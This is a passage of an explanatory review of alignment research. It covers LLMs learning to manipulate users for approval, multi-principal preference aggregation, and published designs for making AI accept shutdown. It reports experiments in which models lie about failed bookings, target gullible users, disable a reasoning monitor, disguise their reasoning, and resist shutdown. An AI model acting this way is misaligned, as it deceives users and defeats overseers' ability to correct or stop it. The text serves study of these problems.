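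Their second test was a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change people's preferences makes them safe only if side effects are unlikely to hurt them. If the articles that best suit someone's current views would also radicalise them, an AI with no incentive to change those views will still show them the articles.

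The method also requires designers to have a correct graph, a way to observe people's tastes, and a moral judgement about which parts of the world are delicate. They must also estimate the reward in a world where the AI took one action but tastes developed as if it had taken another. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify this quantity, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Carroll and colleagues place the method under natural shifts, so it also rules out deliberate improvements and can still push Derek into poetry.

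### Language models trained on users' approval

The news feed and the ice cream are toy examples. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether real language models would learn to exploit people for approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. Each round of training made replies like the approved ones more likely, and the next round used conversations with the updated model. There were about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

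- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the model's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of travelling.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
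- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to give it to those users and appropriate advice to the others. It could tell them apart because the vulnerable users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted in versions where the model wasn't told that these users were gullible.

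A calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose that 2 users in 100 approve of harmful encouragement and disapprove of good advice, that the other 98 do the opposite, and that approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1. Good advice for everyone scores 98 − 2 = 96, harmful encouragement for everyone scores −96, and giving each group what it approves of scores 100. Targeting raises the score however small the vulnerable group is, as long as the model can recognise its members and training finds the strategy.

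Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about successful bookings in the booking setting, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

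Williams and colleagues did not test real users, their conversations lasted only one or two turns, and they admit that the advice setting was unrealistic. In most of the settings, the model exploited wishes that users already had, so the experiments are better evidence of manipulation than of lasting changes in what people want. The advice setting comes closest to the news feed because the model gained by changing what users did and therefore how they later felt.

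### Evidence from real users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. These were exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as Claude confirming a user's persecution story or writing all of a user's messages in a romance. The most common severe kind was distortion of beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

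They also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those where they seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. The rate was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements, and many of those users expressed regret. This resembles the gap between the scores in the news example, since people can approve of something at the time that they wouldn't want on reflection. But the data don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply, and some people may simply like to defer.

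Training directly on these ratings could therefore reward the wrong behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which companies use to rate replies automatically during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. Choosing the replies it rated highest had little effect on the problem in either direction, so the model wasn't biased in the way users appeared to be, but using it didn't correct that bias.

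*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a chatbot already in public use. The developers found that models that predict a thumbs up were unsuitable for direct optimisation. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and to give none after an early clarifying question. The predictions therefore favoured long answers over questions, although asking useful questions is one of the main advantages of an ideal assistant. The developers now use the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies.

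*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes controlled experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. This fills part of the gap that Williams and colleagues left, although persuading someone about an investment is different from changing what they value.

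### What the charge gets right here

This research counts against the historical charge. Russell co-authored the paper by Carroll and colleagues, which finds fault with all eight objectives, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published it. AAAI published the paper on path-specific objectives, which warns that its own method can fail in an unstable environment. In both papers, researchers close to the original frameworks took up a case that CIRL leaves out, and reviewers didn't require them to solve it.

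The logical charge is stronger, because CIRL excludes AIs that change people, as Shah conceded, and the model that includes them has produced no satisfactory objective. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that alignment methods in practice still assume stable preferences, as when a personalised assistant takes a user's current preferences as its target.

The critics mainly worry about an AI that resists correction, but an AI that changes its users may never need to resist. If it makes the people in charge of the off switch content, they will leave it running. Designers could treat those people's judgement as delicate and give the AI an objective that ignores any effects it has through that judgement, but a trained network might still have learned a different goal that gives it a reason to influence them.

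Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want researchers to treat alignment as governing how AI influences people's preferences over time. They want those preferences to change only in ways that people endorse on reflection and that stay within limits on manipulation. That would rule out many bad cases, but Bob the conspiracy theorist might endorse what the AI did to him, so someone has to decide whether his reflection counts.

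Carroll and colleagues suggest letting a person's reward function include a value for changes to the function itself. If the user in the news example counted coming to love outrage as a loss of more than 7, news would be the better feed even when judged by the user's tastes at each moment. The AI might still gain by first making the user mind the change less.

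## One human and one robot, or many

CIRL keeps θ fixed and also assumes that it belongs to only one person. This leaves out conflicts between people, any reason for someone to mislead the AI to win such a conflict, and other people's AIs. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who called CIRL the simplest base case, told Filan that the game people are really playing with advanced AI involves many humans.

The critics simplify in the same way. In an Astral Codex Ten post explaining their argument, Scott Alexander admitted he was ignoring everyone but one person, and said the one-person case was simpler and would show everything he needed. He thought it would take even more work to build an AI that refuses its owner's order to commit murder.

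### Exaggerating to get one's way

Suppose an AI works for Ann and Bob, infers what each of them values, and picks the option with the higher total. Ann values option X at 3 and option Y at 0, while Bob values X at 0 and Y at 4. If both behave honestly, the AI picks Y, because 4 is higher than 3. If Ann acts as if X were worth 10 to her, the AI picks X, so Ann gains 3 and Bob loses 4. Bob can respond by acting as if Y were worth 11 to him.

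In CIRL, Ann and the AI would share a payoff, so she would have no reason to mislead it. With two people, the AI's payoff is the total of both people's payoffs, but Ann cares only about her own, so she may have a reason to mislead it. The AI could scale each person's values to add up to the same amount, but that would remove the information that Bob cares more than Ann does.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, connect this problem to a theorem about voting in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that unless a group's decision rule allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide, someone's best strategy will sometimes depend on what others do. Fickinger and colleagues show that this also applies to an AI that learns from several people's demonstrations, if those people care much more about what the AI does later than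 about the demonstrations. Ann and Bob have only two options, so they could vote honestly, but a vote wouldn't reflect how strongly each of them feels.

Such an AI can be easy to mislead. A sequel also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) examines a common method in which the AI tries to match the average of people's demonstrations. If Ann wants the office at 22°C and Bob wants it at 18°C, the AI settles on 20°C. Ann can get 22°C by acting as if she wanted 26°C. For more complicated tasks, the paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding the most useful misleading demonstration. Its real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Pranksters sent Tay extreme messages, and within a day it was making racist comments.

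### Having people act for themselves

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol vote on three options, with ties broken at random. Ann values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and expects one of the others to vote for her second choice and the other for her third. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth about 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she misreports her preference. The remedy in both papers is to have people teach the AI through actions whose results affect them.

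Now suppose that each person first carries out one option for themselves, and the AI counts this as their vote. Honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to Ann, and misreporting is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she is honest. If she valued her second choice at 0.45, she would misreport, because that would be worth 0.9. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that voting this way reduces the share of possible preferences for which misreporting can benefit someone from a third to a ninth. They also prove that misreporting never benefits anyone, whatever rule the AI uses, if people care enough about their own results compared with what the AI does afterwards.

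In their grid-world simulation, "enough" meant weighting the person's own results about 100 times as heavily as the robot's. For a very powerful AI, the ratio would probably be reversed, because nothing Ann did by hand would matter to her as much as the AI's later decisions. The remedy is therefore weakest for the AIs that critics worry about most.

Honesty may not be enough either. Suppose Ann values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither would choose it, so an AI that sees only their favourites can't tell that it is best. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the AI carry out a person's choice only the first time they make it, which gives people a reason to choose their next favourite afterwards. They prove only a loose limit on how much value is lost. In the worst case, the best total can exceed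 the achieved total by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options. They consider the general problem of manipulation open.

### When people disagree about the facts

People who share an AI may also have different beliefs. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) looks for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. John Harsanyi showed that if everyone has the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, with weights that never change. His result fails when beliefs differ.

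In their example, a robot divides a cake between two people, again called Ann and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an even split.

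No fixed weights produce the bet. With equal weights, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the robot always splits it. If Ann's weight is above two-thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

Desai and colleagues prove that the robot must instead multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has seen. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, Ann's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Ann the whole cake now scores 27 and splitting it scores 20. After three independent observations like this one, Ann's interests would count 729 times as much as Bob's.

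They tested this on a robot in a small grid world. One person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves failed. When every move succeeded, the robot set off towards goal 2 and turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. When moves could fail, the first one failed, and the person who had thought this impossible immediately lost all influence over the robot.

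Both people accept these terms beforehand, but the terms can still be unfair, because someone can end up with almost no say just for being wrong about the facts. Desai and colleagues leave the starting weights to bargaining. They also assume that people know each other's beliefs and goals, which rules out the kind of lying that Fickinger and colleagues study.

### Voting rules in AI training

The study of how to combine people's preferences is called social choice theory. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers should use it. They warn that improvised methods could marginalise some groups and create conflict between groups, or between the AIs that represent them. They illustrate how much the choice of rule matters with 23 voters and three options:

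| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, gives priority to the largest majorities and picks B.

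Developers who train a model on people's comparisons of its replies are using such a rule, even if they never chose one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the standard method ranks replies by their Borda scores. It therefore tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate.

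Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the result, a weakness the method inherits from the Borda count. Suppose A, B and C are replies from a language model, and someone adds a paraphrase of B that the voters like just as much. If the voters split evenly between the two versions, each version gets 35.5 points and C gets 35. B now beats C, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Researchers have also started to study manipulation in this setting. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes recent work on people who misreport their preferences to influence the trained model, and on ways to give them an incentive to report honestly.

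### Several AIs with different principals

Ann and Bob might each have their own AI. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies AIs that each act for one person, called the principal. It distinguishes control, which is whether each AI does what its principal wants, from cooperation, which is whether the AIs work well together.

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coastal road worth 2. If both take the same route, congestion lowers its value for each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast. Suppose the passengers' values are the same as their cars'. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If one had taken the coastal road, the total would have been 8 instead of 6.

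The loss can be much larger. Suppose two AIs get 99 each for their principals if they both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, its principal gets 0 and the other principal gets 100. Each AI does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so both principals get 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, even with perfect control, the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst possible results. Solving the one-person problem perfectly therefore wouldn't guarantee a good outcome for a society with many AIs.

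People may also compete through what they tell their AIs. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models AIs that represent the members of a group. Members whose preferences conflict reveal more about themselves to pull the decision their way, while those whose preferences agree tend to rely on what others reveal.

### Does adding people change the shutdown problem?

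Research on learning values started with a single human but soon went further. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), an early version of the work on differing beliefs, appeared the year after the CIRL paper. Critch and Russell still considered it very difficult to align an AI with even one person, a problem they said "should not be swept under the rug". NeurIPS, ICML and IJCAI, all leading AI conferences, later accepted papers on AI systems with several principals, which is further evidence against the historical charge.

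Work on shutdown has mostly considered only one human. Garber and colleagues changed what each side knows but not the number of players. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* comes a little closer to modelling several humans by allowing for a person with several utility functions in mind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* states that shutdown problems typically assume a single utility model. The delegation games don't model shutdown by several humans either, since only the AIs act in them and no principal can press a switch.

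The number of people matters to the off-switch theorem. The AI that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe has the same payoff as the person at the switch. Suppose instead that the AI serves Ann and Bob equally and Ann holds the switch. The AI is considering an action that it knows is worth 4 to Bob. It thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −3 to Ann, who knows which. The total is 6 or 1, so acting is worth 3.5 on average. If the AI defers, Ann will press the switch when the action is worth −3 to her, which makes the total 0, so deferring is worth only (6 + 0) / 2 = 3. The AI therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even though Ann makes no mistakes and the AI's beliefs are correct.

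If the bad case were worth −6 to Ann, acting would be worth 2 and deferring 3, so the AI would defer. It would also never lose by deferring to a neutral operator who knew both people's values and judged by the total. Without such an operator, someone has to decide whether Ann is entitled to a veto that harms Bob more than it helps her. Soares and colleagues avoided this question in their definition of corrigibility by naming the AI's creators as the people it should cooperate with.

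Bargains like the one over the cake give an AI another reason to resist being switched off. Once the cake looks red, Bob expects to get nothing, so he would switch the robot off and have the cake split if he could. Ann would do the same if it looked green. If both could do this, each would get 20 in every case. The bet is worth 27 to each only if the robot carries on against the loser's wishes. Desai and colleagues recognised that a losing party might want to end the cooperation. In their simulation, the person who wanted goal 2 expected much less from the robot once it turned away.

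Having more people could also make the AI easier to correct. Repeating a shutdown order works on Freedman and Gleave's AI only if the mistakes behind the orders are independent. That is more likely when the orders come from different people, unless those people are working together to manipulate the AI.

The critics' argument applies however many people the AI serves, because an AI that has finished learning from a bad rule has the same reason to resist many people as to resist one. But when it serves several people, its designers can also get wrong how much each person counts. If they leave Bob's preferences out of the total, the AI will treat his objections only as evidence about what Ann wants.

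## Has published work taken on the shutdown problem directly?

Academic venues have published papers since 2015 on AI that has the wrong goal and resists correction, though the historical charge implies they should have published very little on it. Three recent designs try to make an AI accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty about what people want.

### The publication record

These formal papers all deal with an AI that resists shutdown or correction:

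- **2015, AAAI workshop.** Soares and colleagues pose the problem in *Corrigibility*.
- **2016, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI).** In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, study AIs that people repeatedly interrupt. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI agents, summarises their result: such an AI can learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them, and only some learning algorithms can be made safe in this respect.
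- **2018, Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.** Carey publishes the counterexamples to CIRL.
- **2021, NeurIPS.** *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner, Rohin Shah and others, gives conditions under which most goals favour keeping options open, which includes avoiding shutdown.
- **2023, UAI.** Carey and Everitt define human control over shutdown.
- **2024, *Philosophical Studies*.** Elliott Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that, under six assumptions, an AI that prefers staying on will reliably try to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers being off will try to cause it.
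- **2025, AAAI.** Garber and colleagues show that an AI may avoid shutdown even if it shares a rational human's goal.
- **2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.** Thornley and colleagues train simple agents not to care how long they run.
- **2026, AAAI workshop.** Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, presents *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which had been public since 2025.
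- **2026, preprint.** Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, revises a design for goals that accept updates.

Five of these ten papers appeared at conferences and two in journals, so the strongest version of the charge, that such venues would not publish work on the hard case, is false. AAAI had a special track on AI alignment in 2026, which accepted another of Nayebi's papers.

A weaker version could still be true. Nobody can count the papers that researchers never wrote, and rejected ones usually leave no public trace. Hudson, for example, thanks anonymous reviewers in a preprint but doesn't name the venue or say what they decided. Authors may also cut material before reviewers can reject it, as Hadfield-Menell's remark about peer review in 2015 suggests. Almost all the published papers also have theorems, so reviewers may have accepted the hard case only once someone had turned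 it into a tidy formal problem. *Corrigibility*, which has theorems but no solution, appeared only at a workshop, though it may never have been submitted anywhere else.

Ten papers in eleven years is also not many. That could be because reviewers were hostile, or because few people worked on the problem or had anything new to prove about it.

### Human Control

Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot that its developers trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some users enjoy this and others would be better off stopping. The influence diagram contains this path:

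chatbot's first decision → user's request → chatbot's second decision → shutdown → user's utility

The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user and later whether to obey the request. Shutdown has its own node because an AI may agree to stop when it can no longer do so, for instance because it has created other AIs that keep running.

People control the shutdown if three conditions hold:

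- **Obedience.** If the user asks for shutdown, the AI and any AIs it has created shut down.
- **Vigilance.** The user asks for shutdown whenever they would be better off with it, given what they know.
- **Caution.** Shutting down would leave the user with an expected utility of at least 0, a neutral level.

Without the third condition, an AI could make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant user would never switch it off.

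Carey and Everitt prove that an AI that satisfies all three has an expected value of at least 0 for the user. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, the user asks for shutdown and gets it. The outcome is therefore always at least as good as shutting down, which is worth at least 0 on average. For example, suppose a user is equally likely to value the conversation at 1 or −1, and knows which. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate them and does what they ask has an expected value of (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

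Another chatbot could also achieve 0.5 by tricking users into giving the wrong instruction and then doing the opposite. It would stop exactly the conversations that should stop, but a user who came to care only about being obeyed would be worse off than with no chatbot. Requiring the AI to be obedient and the user to be vigilant rules this out. Carey and Everitt prove that both conditions hold if and only if the AI never leaves people worse off than shutdown would, even if their values change, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant. They also describe a CIRL agent that shuts down when it should but lacks this guarantee.

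Carey and Everitt's algorithm considers only policies that satisfy all three conditions and picks the one with the highest reward. The conditions protect the user even if the reward formula contains errors. But checking vigilance and caution requires the user's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function could build an AI to maximise it.

The key assumption is therefore that designers can tell when a person ought to want shutdown. This requires a little less than a full account of human values, since designers only have to compare each plan with shutdown. But the comparison has to be right for every plan the AI might choose, so it is hardly easier than finding a correct prior. Carey and Everitt hope that approximations will be enough, such as having AI advisers debate a plan, using tools that detect lying, and penalising large or irreversible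 effects.

Obedience doesn't depend on values, but someone still has to define what counts as shutdown. Cutting the power to an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off an AI that has delegated its work to others may stop little of that work.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi rewards deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The AI maximises a weighted sum of five objectives, with the largest weight first:

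1. **Deference.** The AI scores 1 if it proposes an action and waits for an answer, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It scores 1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses points for changing how well various other goals are met, compared with doing nothing. One of these goals can be that its own five objectives stay the same.
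5. **The task.** It earns an ordinary reward, which must have a fixed maximum and minimum.

The weights must be far enough apart that gains on lower objectives cannot make up for violating a higher one. Suppose the task reward ranges from −10 to 10, the smallest impact that counts is 0.5, and the weights are 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1. If the AI acts without asking, it loses 200 points on deference. Waiting leaves the switch working, so acting gains nothing on that objective. Even if acting turned a lie into the truth, the largest possible impact into none, and the worst task result into the best, the AI would gain only 120 + 50 + 20 = 190 points.

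Under the single-round theorem, the best policy is to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and keep impact to a minimum, and only then to pursue the task. This holds whatever the AI believes about human values, however often people make mistakes, and whatever each side knows. The problem of fully updated deference does not arise for this AI because it has no uncertainty to resolve. An AI with Carey's sign error would also wait if its designers had set the weights for task rewards as high as 54, because the error affects only the last objective.

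Waiting for approval does not guarantee a good result, since a person may approve a harmful plan. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume the conditions that Carey and Everitt call vigilance and caution. The AI no longer needs to know what people value, but the person answering it has to recognise which plans to refuse.

In a single round, this seems easier to achieve than a correct prior. Engineers don't need a theory of human irrationality to check whether an AI waited and whether its switch works. The low-impact objective is harder, because the weights must grow as the smallest impact that counts gets smaller. If the smallest impact were 0.001 instead of 0.5, the fourth weight would have to exceed 20,000. Nayebi suggests rounding tiny impacts up to a minimum size or ignoring those below a threshold.

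*The Law of Stop* reports a related proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale can always rule out disobeying a shutdown command only if the penalty is infinitely larger than any task reward. Nayebi can use finite weights only because the task reward has a limit and tiny impacts are treated specially.

### When an AI learns the objectives

A trained AI would learn these objectives imperfectly. Nayebi's second theorem limits the chance of failure in one round, where failure means acting or switching off without asking, lying, or having an avoidable impact:

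chance of failure ≤ (planning error + 4 × scoring error) × C

Planning error is how far the AI's policy falls short of the best one, and scoring error is how far its learned score can be from the true score. C depends on the gaps between the weights and is 0.32 for the weights above. If both errors are 0.05, the chance of failure is at most 8%. Errors of 1 are small for a total score that can vary by hundreds of points, but if both errors are 1, the formula gives 160%, which guarantees nothing.

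The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the scoring error to be small in every possible history. A network can have a tiny average error and still score one rare situation very badly. Goal misgeneralisation is this kind of failure, so the theorem depends on training producing accurate scores even in situations it never covered. Even if designers find deference easier to define than human values, a network may not learn it reliably everywhere.

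The multi-step theorem is much weaker than it first appears, because it applies only to AIs that discount future rewards very heavily. It covers AIs that create other AIs by requiring them to pass on the same five objectives. It also requires the gaps between the weights to be large compared with all the reward the AI could get later. Call the smallest of the theorem's three safety margins d. The first weight must be at least 2d and the next three at least d each, which makes at least 5d in total. The theorem also requires d to be more than 2γ / (1 − γ) times this total, where γ is the discount factor. That is possible only if γ is below 1/11, which means a reward one round away counts for less than an eleventh of a reward now, and an AI that short-sighted would hardly plan at all.

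The upper limit on the chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. When γ is below 1/11, the limit is more than 12 times as high for two rounds as for one, and more than 16,000 times as high for five. The accompanying guarantee that people benefit applies only if every safe situation earns the maximum task reward, and even then it allows no error.

Nayebi has become more cautious about applying the design. The 2025 version called it the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggested signals developers could take from existing language models, such as the probability of a stop token as a measure of deference. The 2026 version calls it the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game, but says it is not a ready-made solution for current language models. It leaves methods for learning the objectives to future work.

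### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson starts from a goal that someone has already chosen and changes what the AI is rewarded for. The goal can be almost anything, including a mistaken one. An "update" is any change to the goal that people request through a designated channel, and shutdown counts as an update.

The construction has four steps:

1. Give the AI the option of refusing updates at no cost, as part of every action.
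2. For each action, predict how much total reward the original goal would yield if the AI took that action and refused all updates sent during it.
3. Pay the AI that predicted amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses updates, and have it ignore all later rewards.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

Suppose an AI gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target, but on the way it must cross a tile that sends a shutdown request half the time. It can first press a button that disables the tile, but this detour reduces its reward by 1. The bonus for accepting updates is also 1.

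| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button and accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the AI goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers banned refusals, it would press the button, much as Carey's AI took a detour around its own off switch. After the transformation, it does best by going straight to the target and accepting shutdown. Because it can refuse, it gains nothing from a detour to press the button, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing.

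Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't place value on the AI keeping that goal, and that the AI performs as well as before until someone requests an update. Because the reward arrives before the action takes effect, the AI also has no incentive to tamper with its goal to get more reward. An extension covers AIs that create other AIs, but it needs a list of the actions that would create an AI that resists correction. Hudson leaves the general definition of such actions to others.

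The design requires people to name the right shutdown channels in advance, but it doesn't require a correct prior over human values. A transformed AI has no reason to block a designated channel, provided that blocking it has at least some downside, but it keeps whatever reasons it had to block other channels. In Hudson's first experiment, the intended behaviour includes disabling a shutdown tile that isn't designated. This protects an AI from hijackers, but if its developers forgot to designate the power cable, the AI might also stop them from unplugging it.

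This seems much easier to get right than a model of human values, since developers can list the ways they expect to correct an AI. They also have to give the AI a real power to refuse correction, then rely on training to keep it from using that power. Hudson argues that short-sightedness is a reasonable default for a network, and that training would in any case always reward accepting an update more than refusing it. But if training went wrong, the network could have both a bad goal and the power to refuse correction. Hudson acknowledges that even a successfully trained AI could do serious damage before anyone asked it to stop.

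### Hudson's experiments

The first experiment used a small grid with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was a designated channel. Each active tile sent a shutdown request 90% of the time. Hudson trained each version of the agent 64 times. When both tiles started out active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown through the designated channel in 89% of runs, close to the maximum possible. No other version did so in more than 10% of runs, including one that earned a large reward for shutting down. When only the designated tile was active, agents that couldn't refuse shutdown pressed a button to disable the tile in about 80% of runs.

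In the second experiment, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. In one environment with plenty of fruit, the transformed agent accepted about 98% of these updates and the ordinary agent 5%. An agent with a large reward for updates accepted 96%, but it often passed up ripe fruit to look for an update.

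Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat 92% of the time, which is the intended result because the design makes an AI easier to correct without improving its original goal.

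But Hudson described the transformed goal in the prompt rather than training the models on it, so the result shows that they can follow such a description, not that they would acquire the goal through training. The experiment also didn't test a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone, which might have worked just as well.

Other evidence suggests that plain instructions help, though not reliably. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models partway through a list of maths problems that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88–95% of trials. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

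### What the designs cost

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Thornley's approach also needs no uncertainty about the goal. The agent has no preference between shorter and longer runs, so it has no reason to avoid shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad objects that this makes the agent less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 10 if it presses a button that extends the run. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 10. Thornley's agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5, and the loss grows with the number of coins available in the longer run. Hudson adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

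Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax and doubts that anyone has shown the danger to be great enough to justify it. His paper doesn't discuss the other three designs, but the question of whether the danger justifies the loss applies to them too. Nayebi's AI has to ask before every action, like Freedman and Gleave's household robot. Carey and Everitt's design requires someone to supervise the AI constantly. Hudson's is meant to lose no performance, at least until someone requests an update, which makes it the most attractive of the three if training can produce it.

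*The Law of Stop* instead concludes from the theory that if designers can't guarantee an AI will stop when told to, regulators should require advance limits on what it can do and outside controls that work without its cooperation.

Researchers can also test trained systems without settling which theory is right. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests at different points in recordings of AI agents at work, including developers' own sessions. Because researchers can keep changing the recordings, models are less likely to have seen the test during training. Running this test on a model before and after training with Hudson's rewards would show whether transforming the rewards does more than a well-written prompt.
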